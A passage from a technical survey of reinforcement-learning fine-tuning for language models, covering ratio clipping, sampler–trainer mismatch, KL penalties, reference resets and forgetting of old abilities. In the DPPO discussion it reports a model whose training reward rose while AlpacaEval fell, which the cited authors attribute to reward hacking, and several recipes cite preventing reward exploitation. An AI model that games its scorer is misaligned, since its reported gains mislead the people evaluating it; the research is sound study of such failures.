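$$k = 1+(1-p)\,(e^{d}-1)$$

A difference of d = 0.3 gives a ratio of 1.35 for a token with probability 0.001, which is outside the usual clip range before training has changed anything. For a token with probability 0.99, the same difference gives a ratio of 1.0035. In the mixture-of-experts model measured, the typical size of d hardly depended on the token's probability. Low-probability tokens therefore get the most distorted ratios, and clipping already restrains these tokens most.

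Engineers can use either the trainer's probability or the sampler's recorded probability as the denominator of the ratio. With the trainer's probability, every ratio starts at 1, but clipping then limits change relative to a policy that did not generate the text. The sampler's probability comes from the policy that did generate it, but the ratio can then start above or below 1. A token with a positive advantage gets no gradient if its ratio starts at 1.35, while one that starts at 0.74 can rise by 62% before it reaches the upper limit.

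Neither choice prevented failure in a controlled comparison. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) introduces VeXact, a text generator whose probabilities match the trainer's bit for bit. In GRPO runs on Qwen3-1.7B with a standard generator, the generator and trainer differed little on average, but their log-probabilities for some tokens differed by nearly 1, a probability ratio of about 2.7 or 0.37. All the runs used the same clipped objective.

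| Generator | Denominator of the ratio | Training reward |
|---|---|---|
| VeXact | Identical in both programs | Stayed around 0.93 |
| Standard | Trainer's probability | Fell from 0.87 to about 0.40 within 650 steps, and later to nearly zero |
| Standard | Sampler's probability | Fell to about 0.4 |

The usual warning sign was also missing. With the trainer's probability in the denominator, estimates of KL divergence between the current and old policies stayed close to those of the healthy run while the reward was already falling. In a separate check of the first ten training steps on grade-school maths problems, 17.3% of token probabilities had moved in the wrong direction (for example, down for a token from a good answer), compared with none with VeXact.

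Qi and colleagues found stronger evidence for measuring change from the sampler's probabilities. One of their methods was stable when it did this but collapsed when they switched it to the trainer's recomputed probabilities. That method didn't use a ratio clip, which may explain why measuring from the sampler wasn't enough in the VeXact comparison.

Another remedy is to multiply each token's gradient by k, which corrects for the mismatch without bias, but a few tokens with a huge k can dominate the gradient. Yu and colleagues therefore cap k, with a tighter cap for more probable tokens, so that the limit corresponds to the same disagreement in log-odds at every token probability. Their cap gave the best average score over five maths benchmarks on all three mixture-of-experts models they tested. Engineers can also reduce the mismatch itself by using more precise arithmetic or by making the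 trainer use the same sub-networks that the sampler chose.

### Replacing the clip

Clipping restrains updates, and removing it made GRPO unstable in the Countdown experiment described earlier. But it limits the change unevenly across tokens and does not cap the total change in the distribution. Newer methods change the quantity that triggers clipping, or what happens to a token that reaches the limit.

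Qi and colleagues' Divergence Proximal Policy Optimization (DPPO) still drops the gradient when a good token's probability has risen too far or a bad token's has fallen too far. But it replaces the probability ratio with an estimate of total variation or of the KL divergence KL(old ‖ new). The version that needs the least compute groups all tokens except the sampled one together, so total variation is the change in the sampled token's probability. The rare token that went from 0.001 to 0.003 changed by only 0.002, which is well within the limit, so DPPO keeps its gradient.

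The rule stops the common token that fell from 0.99 to 0.80 if the total-variation threshold is 0.15, but not if it is 0.20, the value Qi and colleagues used in most of their large experiments. Their KL version would also stop it, because the divergence is 0.18 and the threshold is 0.05. The version that tracks only the sampled token has the blind spot that Wang and colleagues identified in 2019. In the example with "add", the sampled token didn't move, so the estimated change is zero. A fuller version would detect the change because it also tracks the 20 most likely tokens, which held 99.4% of the probability at the start of one run. The two versions performed about equally well on maths, so the blind spot may rarely matter there.

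*TROLL* (Becker, Freymuth and colleagues, 2025) replaces the clip with a projection. At each token position, the method computes the KL divergence between the current and old distributions, with the current one first. If the divergence exceeds a limit, the objective uses the distribution closest to the current one that satisfies the limit. This distribution is a weighted geometric average of the current and old ones. For example, if the limit were 0.05 and there were only two tokens, and one token's probability had fallen from 0.99 to 0.80, the projection would raise it back to about 0.945.

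The gradient passes through this calculation, so a token at the limit still contributes to learning. An extra term in the objective pulls the model's actual output back towards the projected one, which clipping does not do. The model can still end a step outside the limit, because the projection applies exactly only to the distribution inside the objective. Storing the full vocabulary of about 152,000 tokens for every position would take too much memory, so TROLL keeps only the most likely ones. Five to ten tokens per position usually account for 99.999% of the probability.

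EPIC keeps a clip but applies it to the prefix ratio. Li and colleagues start from the function r − 1 − ln r, whose average over the old policy's prefixes equals the KL divergence between the two policies' prefix distributions (old policy first). They set a budget for this quantity that grows with prefix length and convert it into upper and lower limits on the ratio. The final objective is less exact than the derivation because it uses the geometric mean of the prefix ratio and gives every token in an answer the same advantage, whereas the exact formula needs a separate advantage for each token. It still applies the limits to each sampled prefix separately.

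Other methods change what happens at the limit. *Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio* (2026) calls GRPO's approach hard clipping, because it removes the gradient, and CISPO's soft clipping, because it keeps the gradient and caps its weight. Probability smoothing, which Dwyer, Sobey and Chapman (2026) propose in *It's Not You, It's Clipping*, is softer still. It mixes the current policy with a share α of the old one before computing the ratio:

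$$\tilde r=(1-\alpha)\,r+\alpha$$

With α = 0.2, probability smoothing reduces a ratio of 3 to 2.6. Dwyer and colleagues describe this as a soft trust region, since the mixed policy is always closer to the old one than the current policy is. But the mixture is used only in the objective, and the unmixed policy generates the next batch. For every token, the gradient is the unclipped gradient multiplied by 1 − α, however far the policy has moved from the old one. This formula suggests that smoothing is equivalent to lowering the learning rate, though Dwyer and colleagues argue that it is different. With Adam, a common optimizer that rescales gradients by their recent size, a constant factor would have almost no effect. Probability smoothing therefore sets no limit on how far an update can move the policy.

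All four methods have beaten clipping in their developers' own tests. The table gives accuracy in per cent for every test except AlpacaEval 2.0, for which it gives a win rate adjusted for length. In that test, a judge model compares answers to open-ended requests with a baseline model's answers.

| Replacement | Model | Benchmark | Clipping | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPPO | Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | AlpacaEval 2.0 | 77.1 | 80.9 |
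| TROLL | Qwen3-8B | Held-out problems from the training set's source | 64.0 | 69.1 |
| TROLL | Qwen3-8B | Seven other maths tests | 54.1 | 55.1 |
| EPIC | Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base | Four maths competitions | 28.7 (per token), 32.8 (whole message) | 39.3 |
| Probability smoothing | Qwen2-Math-1.5B | MATH (competition problems) | 52.3 | 59.6 |
| Probability smoothing | Qwen2.5-0.5B, trained on GSM8K | GSM8K (grade-school problems) | 54.1 | 53.0 |

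TROLL has the broadest support. Becker and colleagues tested it with five ways of computing advantages and several model families, and reported typical gains of 3 to 10 percentage points in maths and 7 to 18 in programming. TROLL's projection affected roughly as many tokens as clipping did, so the improvement doesn't come from restraining more tokens. But the gain over GRPO shrank to one point on the wider set of maths tests, and the experiments covered only models with up to 14 billion parameters and no mixture-of-experts layers.

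EPIC's lead of more than ten points over GRPO should be discounted more heavily. Li and colleagues took eight gradient steps per batch, so the choice of limit matters more than it would with one or two. They also picked each method's best checkpoint using the same four competitions they report scores on. GRPO with a higher upper clip limit scored 34.0 to EPIC's 38.1, so that change alone removes much of the lead.

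The most informative baseline for probability smoothing is training with one update per batch, where clipping never acts. On Qwen2-Math-1.5B, this baseline scored 58.3 on MATH, 1.3 points below smoothing and 6 points above clipping. So, at least in a small model, training with one update per batch achieves most of smoothing's apparent gain over clipping without any replacement for the clip. In a single exploratory run with a 7-billion-parameter model, however, the baseline collapsed to zero, while smoothing and clipping did not.

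Qi and colleagues report that DPPO learned faster and reached higher scores than GRPO in all five of their large maths experiments, most of them on Qwen3-30B-A3B models. Their AlpacaEval result, from step 150, is more relevant to preserving abilities because the benchmark tests open-ended answers and was not part of the training reward. By step 450 the training reward had risen from 51 to 70, but AlpacaEval scores had fallen, even though the limit on each update was in force throughout. Qi and colleagues attribute the fall to reward hacking, meaning that the model had learned to exploit flaws in the scorer.

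## Do small updates keep the model near its starting point?

The clip range is centred on the current model at the start of each batch, so clipping limits how fast the model changes but not how far it can move from its starting point.

### Twenty updates at the limit

If a token's probability starts at 1% and rises by the full factor of 1.2 in each of 20 batches, it ends at 0.01 × 1.2²⁰ ≈ 0.38, even though every ratio stays within the clip range. The table treats all other tokens as one group and gives KL divergence in nats.

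| Batches | Probability | KL(old‖current), latest batch | KL(start‖current) | KL(current‖start) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.012 | 0.0002 | 0.0002 | 0.0002 |
| 5 | 0.025 | 0.0004 | 0.006 | 0.008 |
| 10 | 0.062 | 0.0010 | 0.035 | 0.062 |
| 15 | 0.154 | 0.0027 | 0.128 | 0.288 |
| 20 | 0.383 | 0.0088 | 0.432 | 1.106 |

The first update has a KL divergence of about 0.0002, and the divergences of the 20 separate updates add up to about 0.04. The divergence between the starting and final policies is much larger, at about 0.43 with the starting policy as the first argument and about 1.11 with the final policy first. An engineer who watched only the per-batch figure would therefore badly underestimate the drift.

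Repeated small updates can also make a likely token rare. If a refusal depends on a token with a probability of 90%, and each batch cuts that probability by a fifth, it falls to about 1% after 20 batches.

This is an idealised case. Real tokens rarely move by the full factor every time, and the updates from different batches partly cancel. The push towards a token also fades as the token becomes common, because answers that all contain it and all score the same have no advantage over one another. But real runs are much longer than 20 batches. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports 10,400 training steps for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model that went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning. Each batch of generated text was used for 16 steps, so the old policy changed about 650 times. Over 650 batches, a token has to gain only 0.56% of its current probability per batch to climb from 1% to 38%, and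 an ordinary clip would not limit changes that small.

So the second step of the argument for clipping, that small updates keep the model near its starting point, doesn't follow from how clipping works. A clipped run may still stay near its starting point, but because of something other than clipping.

### A penalty on distance from the start

The usual tool for limiting total distance is a KL penalty to the reference policy. It subtracts a multiple of the drift from the score:

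$$\max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[R(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

Here x is the prompt, y is the model's answer, R is the score and β is the penalty per nat of divergence. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) calls the divergence with the two policies in this order reverse KL, as does most of the field, while *Probe with Participation Trophies* calls it forward KL.

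With β = 0, the objective depends only on the expected score. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that it then "makes no reference to the base model", which allows catastrophic forgetting. Adding a clip around the old policy doesn't change that, because the base model is still only the starting point for training and not part of the objective.

With β above zero, the objective has a best policy that depends on the reference however long training lasts:

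$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\ \propto\ \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{R(x,y)/\beta}$$

*Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) describes β as a guard against drifting too far from a reference model that may be a good generalist. If the 1% token from the earlier example scores 1 and every other token scores 0, its optimal probability is 2.7% with β = 1, 36% with β = 0.25, and 99.6% with β = 0.1, regardless of how many batches the model trains on.

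A small β can make the penalty weak. Raising a probability from 1% to certainty adds 4.6 nats of divergence, so with β = 0.001 the penalty subtracts less than 0.005 points, against a gain of 0.99. The penalty can still add up over a long answer. At the same β, an answer of 10,000 tokens that diverges by 0.05 nats per token loses half a point.

### Where the penalty goes, and how engineers estimate it

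Engineers commonly estimate the KL divergence from sampled tokens in three ways. If ρ is the reference policy's probability of the sampled token divided by the current policy's, the three estimators are K1 = −ln ρ, K2 = ½(ln ρ)² and K3 = ρ − 1 − ln ρ. K1 is the difference in log-probability used in the first section. In the example there, "yes" rose from 0.50 to 0.84, and the true KL(current ‖ reference) is 0.253.

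| Estimator | If the sample is "yes" | If the sample is "no" | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| K1 | 0.519 | −1.139 | 0.253 |
| K2 | 0.135 | 0.649 | 0.217 |
| K3 | 0.114 | 0.986 | 0.253 |

K1 and K3 are right on average. K3 is also never negative and varies less, which explains its popularity.

The older practice, from PPO training on human preferences, is to subtract the estimate from the reward. In the usual arrangement, described in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the model receives the score at the end of the answer and a share of the penalty at each token. GRPO instead puts the estimate directly into the loss, the quantity that the optimizer differentiates. *DeepSeek-R1* explains that a penalty in the reward accumulates over the answer and so may discourage long answers, whereas DeepSeek wanted the model to reason at length.

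The choice matters because an estimator with the right average value can have the wrong average gradient. Shah and colleagues show that K1 in the loss has an average gradient of zero. In the example, if the model's only weight is the log-odds of "yes", each "yes" sample contributes 0.16 and each "no" sample contributes −0.84. With 84% "yes" and 16% "no", these contributions cancel on average, so the KL penalty adds only noise to the gradient.

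Using K3 in the loss does pull the model back, but it follows the gradient of the opposite divergence at each token, the one that puts the reference policy first. When "yes" has a probability of 0.84, the pull on it is 0.34, while the intended penalty would give 0.22. At 0.99, the pull is 0.49 instead of 0.05. Nearly all of that 0.49 comes from the one sample in a hundred that is "no", which has a weight of 50. *Read on DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), an engineer's notes on that model, explains that such gradients can grow without bound when the current policy gives a token far less probability than the reference does. DeepSeek's correction multiplies K3 by the ratio of current to old probability, which restores the intended gradient at each token. Another fix, in the training library verl, reports K3's value but uses K2's gradient. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) proves that K2's gradient is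 unbiased when the model being updated has just generated the text.

Shah and colleagues tested K1 and K3 in both positions by training Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on competition maths, with β from 0.05 to 1.

| Estimator | In the reward | In the loss |
|---|---|---|
| K1 | Stable; intended gradient | Often unstable; zero average gradient |
| K3 | Partial or complete collapse | Stable; gradient of the opposite divergence |

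With β = 0.05, using K1 in the reward beat using K3 in the loss on Qwen by a relative average of 6% on maths and 19% on college physics, chemistry and biology questions. On Llama the gain was larger on maths (16%) than on science (4%), so the experiment doesn't establish that the correct gradient mainly helps outside the training domain. The results are still a reason to check which estimator a recipe used before concluding anything from its β. In the stable configurations, a larger β meant lower scores.

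### Who keeps the penalty and who drops it

Some training recipes published in 2025 and 2026 keep the penalty and others drop it. Those that keep it do so mostly to prevent damaged output or reward hacking, the textbook reason for the penalty. *ReviewGuard* (2026), which trains a model to help with peer review, uses a coefficient of 0.1 to prevent over-optimization. *CatalyticMLLM* (2026), on a model for catalytic materials, keeps the penalty to prevent "language degradation, format drift" and outputs that exploit the reward. *RECIPE* (2026), on planning from instructional videos, uses β = 0.04. *PowerGenie* (2026), on designing power converters, multiplies β by exp(α(KL − target)) during training, where α sets the speed of adjustment, so the penalty grows stronger when drift exceeds the target and weaker when drift is below it. In all four, the reference is a checkpoint from before reinforcement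 learning, often one already given supervised training on the task. The penalty then preserves that checkpoint's behavior, including any damage from the supervised stage.

Most recipes that drop the KL penalty train models to reason at length, using a program to check their answers. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to replicate that model, lists Open-Reasoner-Zero, DAPO, Dr. GRPO, SRPO, MiMo and Skywork-OR1 among them. GLM-5 and Kimi K3 also omit the penalty. Open-Reasoner-Zero's developers found that it limited the growth in answer length. When Skywork-OR1's developers included it in the loss, the KL divergence fell quickly towards zero and scores on AIME 2024, a maths competition, stopped improving. The penalty doesn't always block learning, since Light-R1 and Logic-RL kept it and also reported large gains.

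*Aryabhata 2* (2026), on a model for science and maths exams, drops the penalty for drifting from the reference model because two H100 processors didn't have enough memory for both the policy and the reference model.

In *Nemotron-Cascade*, Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained NVIDIA's models without a KL term and took a single gradient step on each batch, so clipping never acted. They did this even in the stage that used a learned scorer, where the textbook argument for a KL penalty is strongest. They still report that later stages rarely hurt scores on earlier benchmarks. Clipping can't explain this result, which they attribute partly to the model training on its own text.

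*DeepTool* (2026), on a model that uses tools while it reasons, shows how easily clipping and a KL penalty can be confused. It presents clipping as a way to prevent "excessive deviation from the reference policy". But the ratio in its printed objective divides the current policy's probability by the same probability with gradients switched off. That ratio is always 1, so clipping would never affect it, and even an active clip would limit deviation from the old policy rather than the reference policy. The objective also contains a KL term that would penalize deviation from the reference policy, but the training settings give its coefficient, β, as 0.0.

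A KL penalty that measures distance from a recent policy, rather than from the original model, limits how far the model moves in each update but, like clipping, can still let it drift far from its starting point. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) adds such a penalty to its GRPO baseline, with β = 0.04 and distance measured from the policy that generated the batch. Without the penalty, GRPO collapsed when the only reward came at the end of a task. The models in those experiments started from random weights, so they had no earlier abilities to protect.

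*Enhancing Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning with an Online Refiner* (2026) explains that a penalty with a fixed reference can stop the policy from reaching the best solution, but training without any constraint often produces incoherent text. Shah and colleagues found evidence that the penalty can also steady training when the training text is out of date. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on text from copies that were 5 to 20 updates old. With β = 0.005, the two stable configurations kept training steady when it was unstable without a penalty.

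### Resetting the reference

One compromise is a reference reset, in which engineers keep the penalty but occasionally replace the reference policy with a copy of the current policy. The measured divergence drops to zero, so the model can move further from the old reference.

DeepSeek-R1-Zero was trained with a KL penalty coefficient of β = 0.001 and a reference model that was replaced every 400 steps. *DeepSeek-R1* explains that a policy can move far from its initial reference over thousands of steps, and that the resets balance stability against room to explore. The first reinforcement learning stage of DeepSeek-R1 used the same β and interval, with a clip range of ε = 10. This lets a ratio rise to 11 before the clip acts and sets no effective lower limit, because 1 − 10 is negative and a ratio can't be. The clip therefore hardly restrained the policy, and the reference kept moving.

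Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Up RL*, give the fullest account of resets. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on maths, code, science, puzzles and instruction following for about 16,000 GPU hours, with a KL penalty weighted at β = 0.0001. They kept the penalty because they think the other groups' reason for dropping it, that a model must diverge to learn long reasoning, applies mostly to base models, and their checkpoint could already reason coherently. But the KL term came to dominate the loss, and updates shrank. When scores fell or levelled off, they reset both the reference model and the optimizer state.

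The first run ended with falling validation scores, and simply extending it led to a sharp drop on programming problems. After a reset of the reference model and optimizer state, the second run continued with the same setup and the scores improved. This is decent evidence that the reset helped, though it doesn't show whether the new reference or the fresh optimizer state was responsible. Later resets coincided with changes to the data, the reward or the number of answers per question, so they are harder to interpret. In other stretches of training, the divergence from the reference spiked despite an active clip, four gradient steps per batch and a small KL penalty.

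The formula for the best policy shows what resets do to the limit. Each period multiplies the reference by $e^{R/\beta}$, and the result becomes the next reference. If training reaches the best policy every time, then after i periods

$$\pi_i(y\mid x)\ \propto\ \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{iR(x,y)/\beta}$$

where π_ref is the original reference. This equals the result of a single period with β divided by i. With β = 1, the 1% token reaches 2.7% after the first period, 36% after the fourth and 99.6% after the tenth. A penalty with regular resets is therefore a slower version of the clip: it limits the distance within each period and leaves the total open. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses resets for exactly this purpose. It rewards shorter answers, and the moving reference keeps the model from shortening them so fast that it forgets how to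 reason.

Resetting the reference model does more than lower β. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compares resets with a schedule that keeps the original reference and uses β/i in period i, which in theory has the same best policy. Resets performed best, followed by the schedule and then a constant β. The proposed explanation is that each reset keeps the policy near a region where the learned scorer had proved reliable, while the schedule lets it move away. This helps with the new task, but resets have a drawback for preserving old abilities because the objective no longer refers to the original model. The KL curve also restarts at zero, even though the policy is as far from the original model as it was before the reset.

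### A clip with a fixed centre

Engineers could instead fix the clip's centre at the initial model. The clip would then stop rewarding movement beyond a set distance from the start, as the preservation argument requires. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) compared this with a moving centre. The method applies PPO's clip to supervised training, in which the model imitates example answers. It gives every example token an advantage of 1, so only the upper limit matters. With ε = 0.28 and a fixed centre, a token whose probability starts at 1% gets no further gradient once its probability passes 1.28%.

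Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was trained on long maths solutions. The two AIME tests measure the trained skill. The other two tests measure different abilities, with TruthfulQA testing resistance to common misconceptions and IFEval testing instruction following.

| Centre of the clip | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | TruthfulQA | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (Model before training) | 11.25 | 8.75 | 66.10 | 73.94 |
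| Initial model, never updated | 13.02 | 11.15 | 66.61 | 76.46 |
| Moves every 16 steps | 21.56 | 23.54 | 66.10 | 69.33 |
| Moves every 8 steps | 19.38 | 21.98 | 67.16 | 73.03 |
| Moves every 4 steps | 22.50 | 22.92 | 66.72 | 72.08 |

The model gained about 2 points on each maths test with the fixed centre and 8 to 15 with a moving one. Instruction following rose slightly with the fixed centre and fell by 1 to 5 points with the moving ones, a much smaller drop than under ordinary supervised training. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the old policy has to move for the method to work well. How often it should move is less clear, because the minibatch size changed along with the interval and the scores don't follow a steady trend.

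Clipping around a fixed centre probably performs worse here than it would in reinforcement learning. Here the model trains on someone else's solutions, which contain many tokens it finds unlikely, and those tokens reach a fixed limit almost at once. A model that trains on its own answers mostly sees tokens it already favours. Still, the fixed-centre version, which limits distance from the starting model, barely learned. PPO, GRPO and Liao and colleagues' multi-agent framework use the other version, which does not limit that distance.

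## Is it clipping that preserves old abilities?

The third step of the argument is that a model that stays near its starting point keeps its abilities. Researchers have checked this by training single models on a new task and then testing them on old ones. They mostly find that models that drift less forget less, but they disagree about what limits the drift. Two groups credit training on the model's own answers. A third group found that a robot model kept most of its other skills with clipping and lost nearly all of them without it.

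### Drift on the new task as a predictor

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning on example answers. They trained separate copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on maths, chemistry questions and tool use, and trained OpenVLA-7B, a model that controls a robot arm, to pick up a can in simulation. The reinforcement learning runs rewarded success with 1 and failure with 0, and did not penalise distance from the reference. The supervised runs trained the models to imitate other models, such as DeepSeek-R1 for maths and GPT-4o for chemistry. To measure forgetting, they tested the language models on six unrelated benchmarks, including ones for general knowledge, instruction following and programming, and the robot model on opening and closing drawers.

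A single run can avoid forgetting by learning little, so the experiment compared the best combinations of new and old scores across dozens of models trained with each method. Reinforcement learning improved scores on the new task while the old scores barely changed. With supervised training, models lost old abilities as they gained new ones, most sharply in maths. Both methods used learning rates of similar size, so step size is unlikely to explain the gap.

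The next experiments tested what predicts the amount of forgetting. They used a small image classifier because training language models hundreds of times costs too much. The classifier was first trained on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, then on digits alone, and forgetting was measured as the loss of accuracy on clothing. For digits, any answer of the right parity counted as correct. For a 4, the network could answer 0, 2, 4, 6 or 8, so it could solve the task in many different ways, as a language model can with most questions.

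They fitted a curve between forgetting and each candidate measure. R² is the share of the variation in forgetting that the curve accounts for.

| Measure of change | R² |
|---|---|
| KL(base‖fine-tuned) | 0.96 |
| KL(fine-tuned‖base) | 0.93 |
| Total variation | 0.80 |
| Change in weights (best of three measures) | 0.58 |
| Change in internal activations (best of two measures) | 0.55 |

The first three measures were computed only on digits, so an engineer could predict forgetting without any data from the old task. In the language models, KL(base‖fine-tuned) predicted forgetting with an R² of 0.71. Reinforcement fine-tuning usually penalizes the reverse, KL(fine-tuned‖base), which predicted forgetting almost as well in the toy setting.

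A correlation like this could arise if some third factor caused both drift and forgetting. Shenfeld and colleagues therefore calculated the digit labels that give perfect accuracy with the least KL divergence, and trained the network on them with supervised learning. It forgot even less than it did under reinforcement learning. They also trained a network to copy the outputs of one trained with reinforcement learning, and it scored about the same as the original on both tasks. In this setting, then, forgetting depends on which solution the network reaches and hardly at all on the algorithm used to reach it.

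The evidence from language models is less consistent. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) measured the same divergence and found a correlation of only 0.52 with forgetting, so a linear fit would explain about 27% of the variation. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, in two supervised ways. Imitating a larger model produced a KL of 9.2 and lowered scores on other tasks by 11.9 points. Imitating the model's own initial answers produced a KL of 3.0 but lowered those scores by 14.0 points. Some of the scatter may be noise, because they estimated each divergence from 100 examples. KL over a whole answer also grows with the answer's length, which makes values from different tasks hard to compare. Drift still seems useful as a warning of forgetting, but low drift seems a poor guarantee that a model has kept its old abilities.

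### Why a model's own answers keep it close

Suppose the actor can answer a question correctly with "6" or "six", or wrongly with "7". The table shows two ways it could reach 99% accuracy.

| Policy | "6" | "six" | "7" | KL(base‖fine-tuned) | KL(fine-tuned‖base) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |
| Scales up its own right answers | 0.74 | 0.25 | 0.01 | 1.18 | 0.46 |
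| Imitates a teacher who writes "six" | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 2.91 | 1.76 |

Reinforcement learning samples the model's own answers, so it mostly reinforces right answers the model already gives. Supervised training teaches the model to copy the teacher's habits, including those that have no bearing on whether an answer is right.

Shenfeld and colleagues prove this for rewards of 0 or 1. Sampling from a policy and keeping only the right answers gives the always-correct distribution with the smallest KL(new‖old). Fitting the policy to that distribution and repeating the process leads to the always-correct policy with the smallest KL(new‖starting). The proof assumes a mathematically convenient family of policies that doesn't include neural networks. Ordinary gradient steps also favour whichever right answer is already more common, so a real model might end up writing only "6". Its KL(fine-tuned‖base)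 would still be lower, at 0.80, than the 1.90 for a model that writes only "six".

The theorem involves neither a clip nor a KL penalty. Without a penalty, the objective doesn't refer to the base model, but the base model still affects the result because training starts from it and uses its samples. This influence is only a tendency, which the objective doesn't enforce.

Reinforcement learning also differs from imitation by lowering the probability of wrong answers. To find out which difference matters, Shenfeld and colleagues ran four methods on the chemistry questions.

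| Method | Training answers | Learns from wrong answers? | Drift and forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | The model's own | Yes | Small |
| 1–0 REINFORCE | The model's own | No | Small |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Another model's | No | Large |
| SimPO | Other models' | Yes | Large |

REINFORCE is the basic policy-gradient method, and its 1–0 version trains the model to imitate its own correct answers. SimPO trains on pairs of right and wrong answers. Shenfeld and colleagues credit on-policy data because the results depend on where the answers came from. They didn't vary the clip. Their GRPO runs made one or two updates per batch, so clipping could affect only the second update, if any. The robot runs used REINFORCE, which has no clip.

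Chen and colleagues ruled out clipping more clearly by updating the model immediately after it generated each group of answers, so clipping never took effect. In the table below, gain is the rise in accuracy on the trained task, in percentage points. Loss is the average fall on the other tasks, which included maths problems and two safety tests, so a negative loss is an improvement. The supervised models imitated a 70-billion-parameter Llama model.

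| Model | Trained task | Supervised gain | Supervised loss | GRPO gain | GRPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Instruction following | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | General knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Instruction following | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
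| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | General knowledge | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Countdown | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

In a separate test of open-ended conversation, supervised training on Countdown cut the Llama model's win rate against GPT-4 from 41.6% to zero, while GRPO left it at 42.0%. The GRPO runs used a KL penalty (β = 0.05), but removing it made little difference except when Llama models trained on instruction following. Plain REINFORCE learned less than GRPO but also forgot little, so GRPO's way of computing advantages doesn't explain the low forgetting either.

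Chen and colleagues explain the result by the order of the two distributions in the KL divergence. Supervised training minimizes KL(target‖policy), where the target is an ideal policy for the task. This heavily penalizes a policy for missing anything the target does, so the policy spreads out to cover the whole target. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty minimizes KL(policy‖target), which penalizes the policy for placing probability where the target has little. A policy can do well by covering only part of the target, so one might expect reinforcement learning to abandon old abilities more readily.

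A simulation gave that result for a very simple policy. The target had two peaks, one for old knowledge and one for the new task, and the policy was a single bell curve that started on the old peak. By the time the policy had covered 90% of the new peak, it had lost 0.64 of its overlap with the old peak under the supervised objective and 0.70 under the reinforcement objective. The order reversed when the policy had two bell curves, one of them already near the old peak. Reinforcement learning moved the other curve to the new peak and barely changed the one near the old peak. Under the supervised objective, probability moved away from the old peak, and the policy lost 0.12 of its overlap with it.

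Language models presumably resemble the two-curve policy more closely, since they can already do many things. But the simulation only models curves on a line, so it suggests how on-policy training could protect old abilities without showing that this happens in a language model. In the simulation, the policy trained with reinforcement learning also began to forget when the new peak was further away. On-policy training may therefore protect old abilities less when the new task is very unlike anything the model already does.

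Results from Wang and colleagues' Nemotron-Cascade models, trained with one step per batch and no KL penalty, fit the on-policy account at a larger scale. After a series of reinforcement learning stages that ended with programming and software engineering, the 8-billion-parameter model still scored 0.7 points higher on MMLU than it had before reinforcement learning.

### Removing the clip from a robot model

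The best evidence for clipping comes from robotics. In *Preserving Foundational Capabilities in Flow-Matching VLAs through Conservative SFT*, Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026) started from π0, a model that controls a robot arm from camera images and a written instruction. They trained it in simulation on one task from a set about spatial arrangements. Its initial success rate on that task was 25%. They stopped training with each method when the model reached a similar success rate on the task, then tested it on two other sets of ten tasks, one about handling different objects and one about different goals.

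| Method | Trained task | Objects | Goals | Average of objects and goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.25 | 0.58 | 0.40 | 0.49 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| PPO without clipping | 0.87 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| PPO with ε = 0.2 | 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.32 | 0.39 |

The two PPO runs gathered experience in the same way and differed only in the clip, so comparing them tests the preservation claim directly. The clipped model kept about four fifths of its earlier success rate. The unclipped model kept almost none, although it had learned the new task slightly less well. The difference is far too large to be due to chance in the test trials. But the published error margins are about what chance variation over 200 trials per set would produce, so they don't cover differences between training runs. A second pair of runs would make the result much more convincing.

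PPO's clip limits the probability ratio between the updated policy and the policy that collected the data. It doesn't block updates that would move the model too far from its pretrained weights, as Zhang and colleagues claim. More plausibly, clipping prevented a few very large updates that would have damaged the model's other skills.

Zhang and colleagues also show that a model can keep more of its abilities without clipping or training on its own data. Their main proposal is a form of supervised training that gives less weight to examples that the model assigns low probability. On π0, it matched ordinary supervised training's score of 0.90 on the trained task and averaged 0.34 on the other tasks, compared with 0.09 for ordinary training. Training with an explicit penalty on distance from the original model averaged only 0.05 on those other tasks, though the penalty's weight was small.

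### Adding a clip to supervised training

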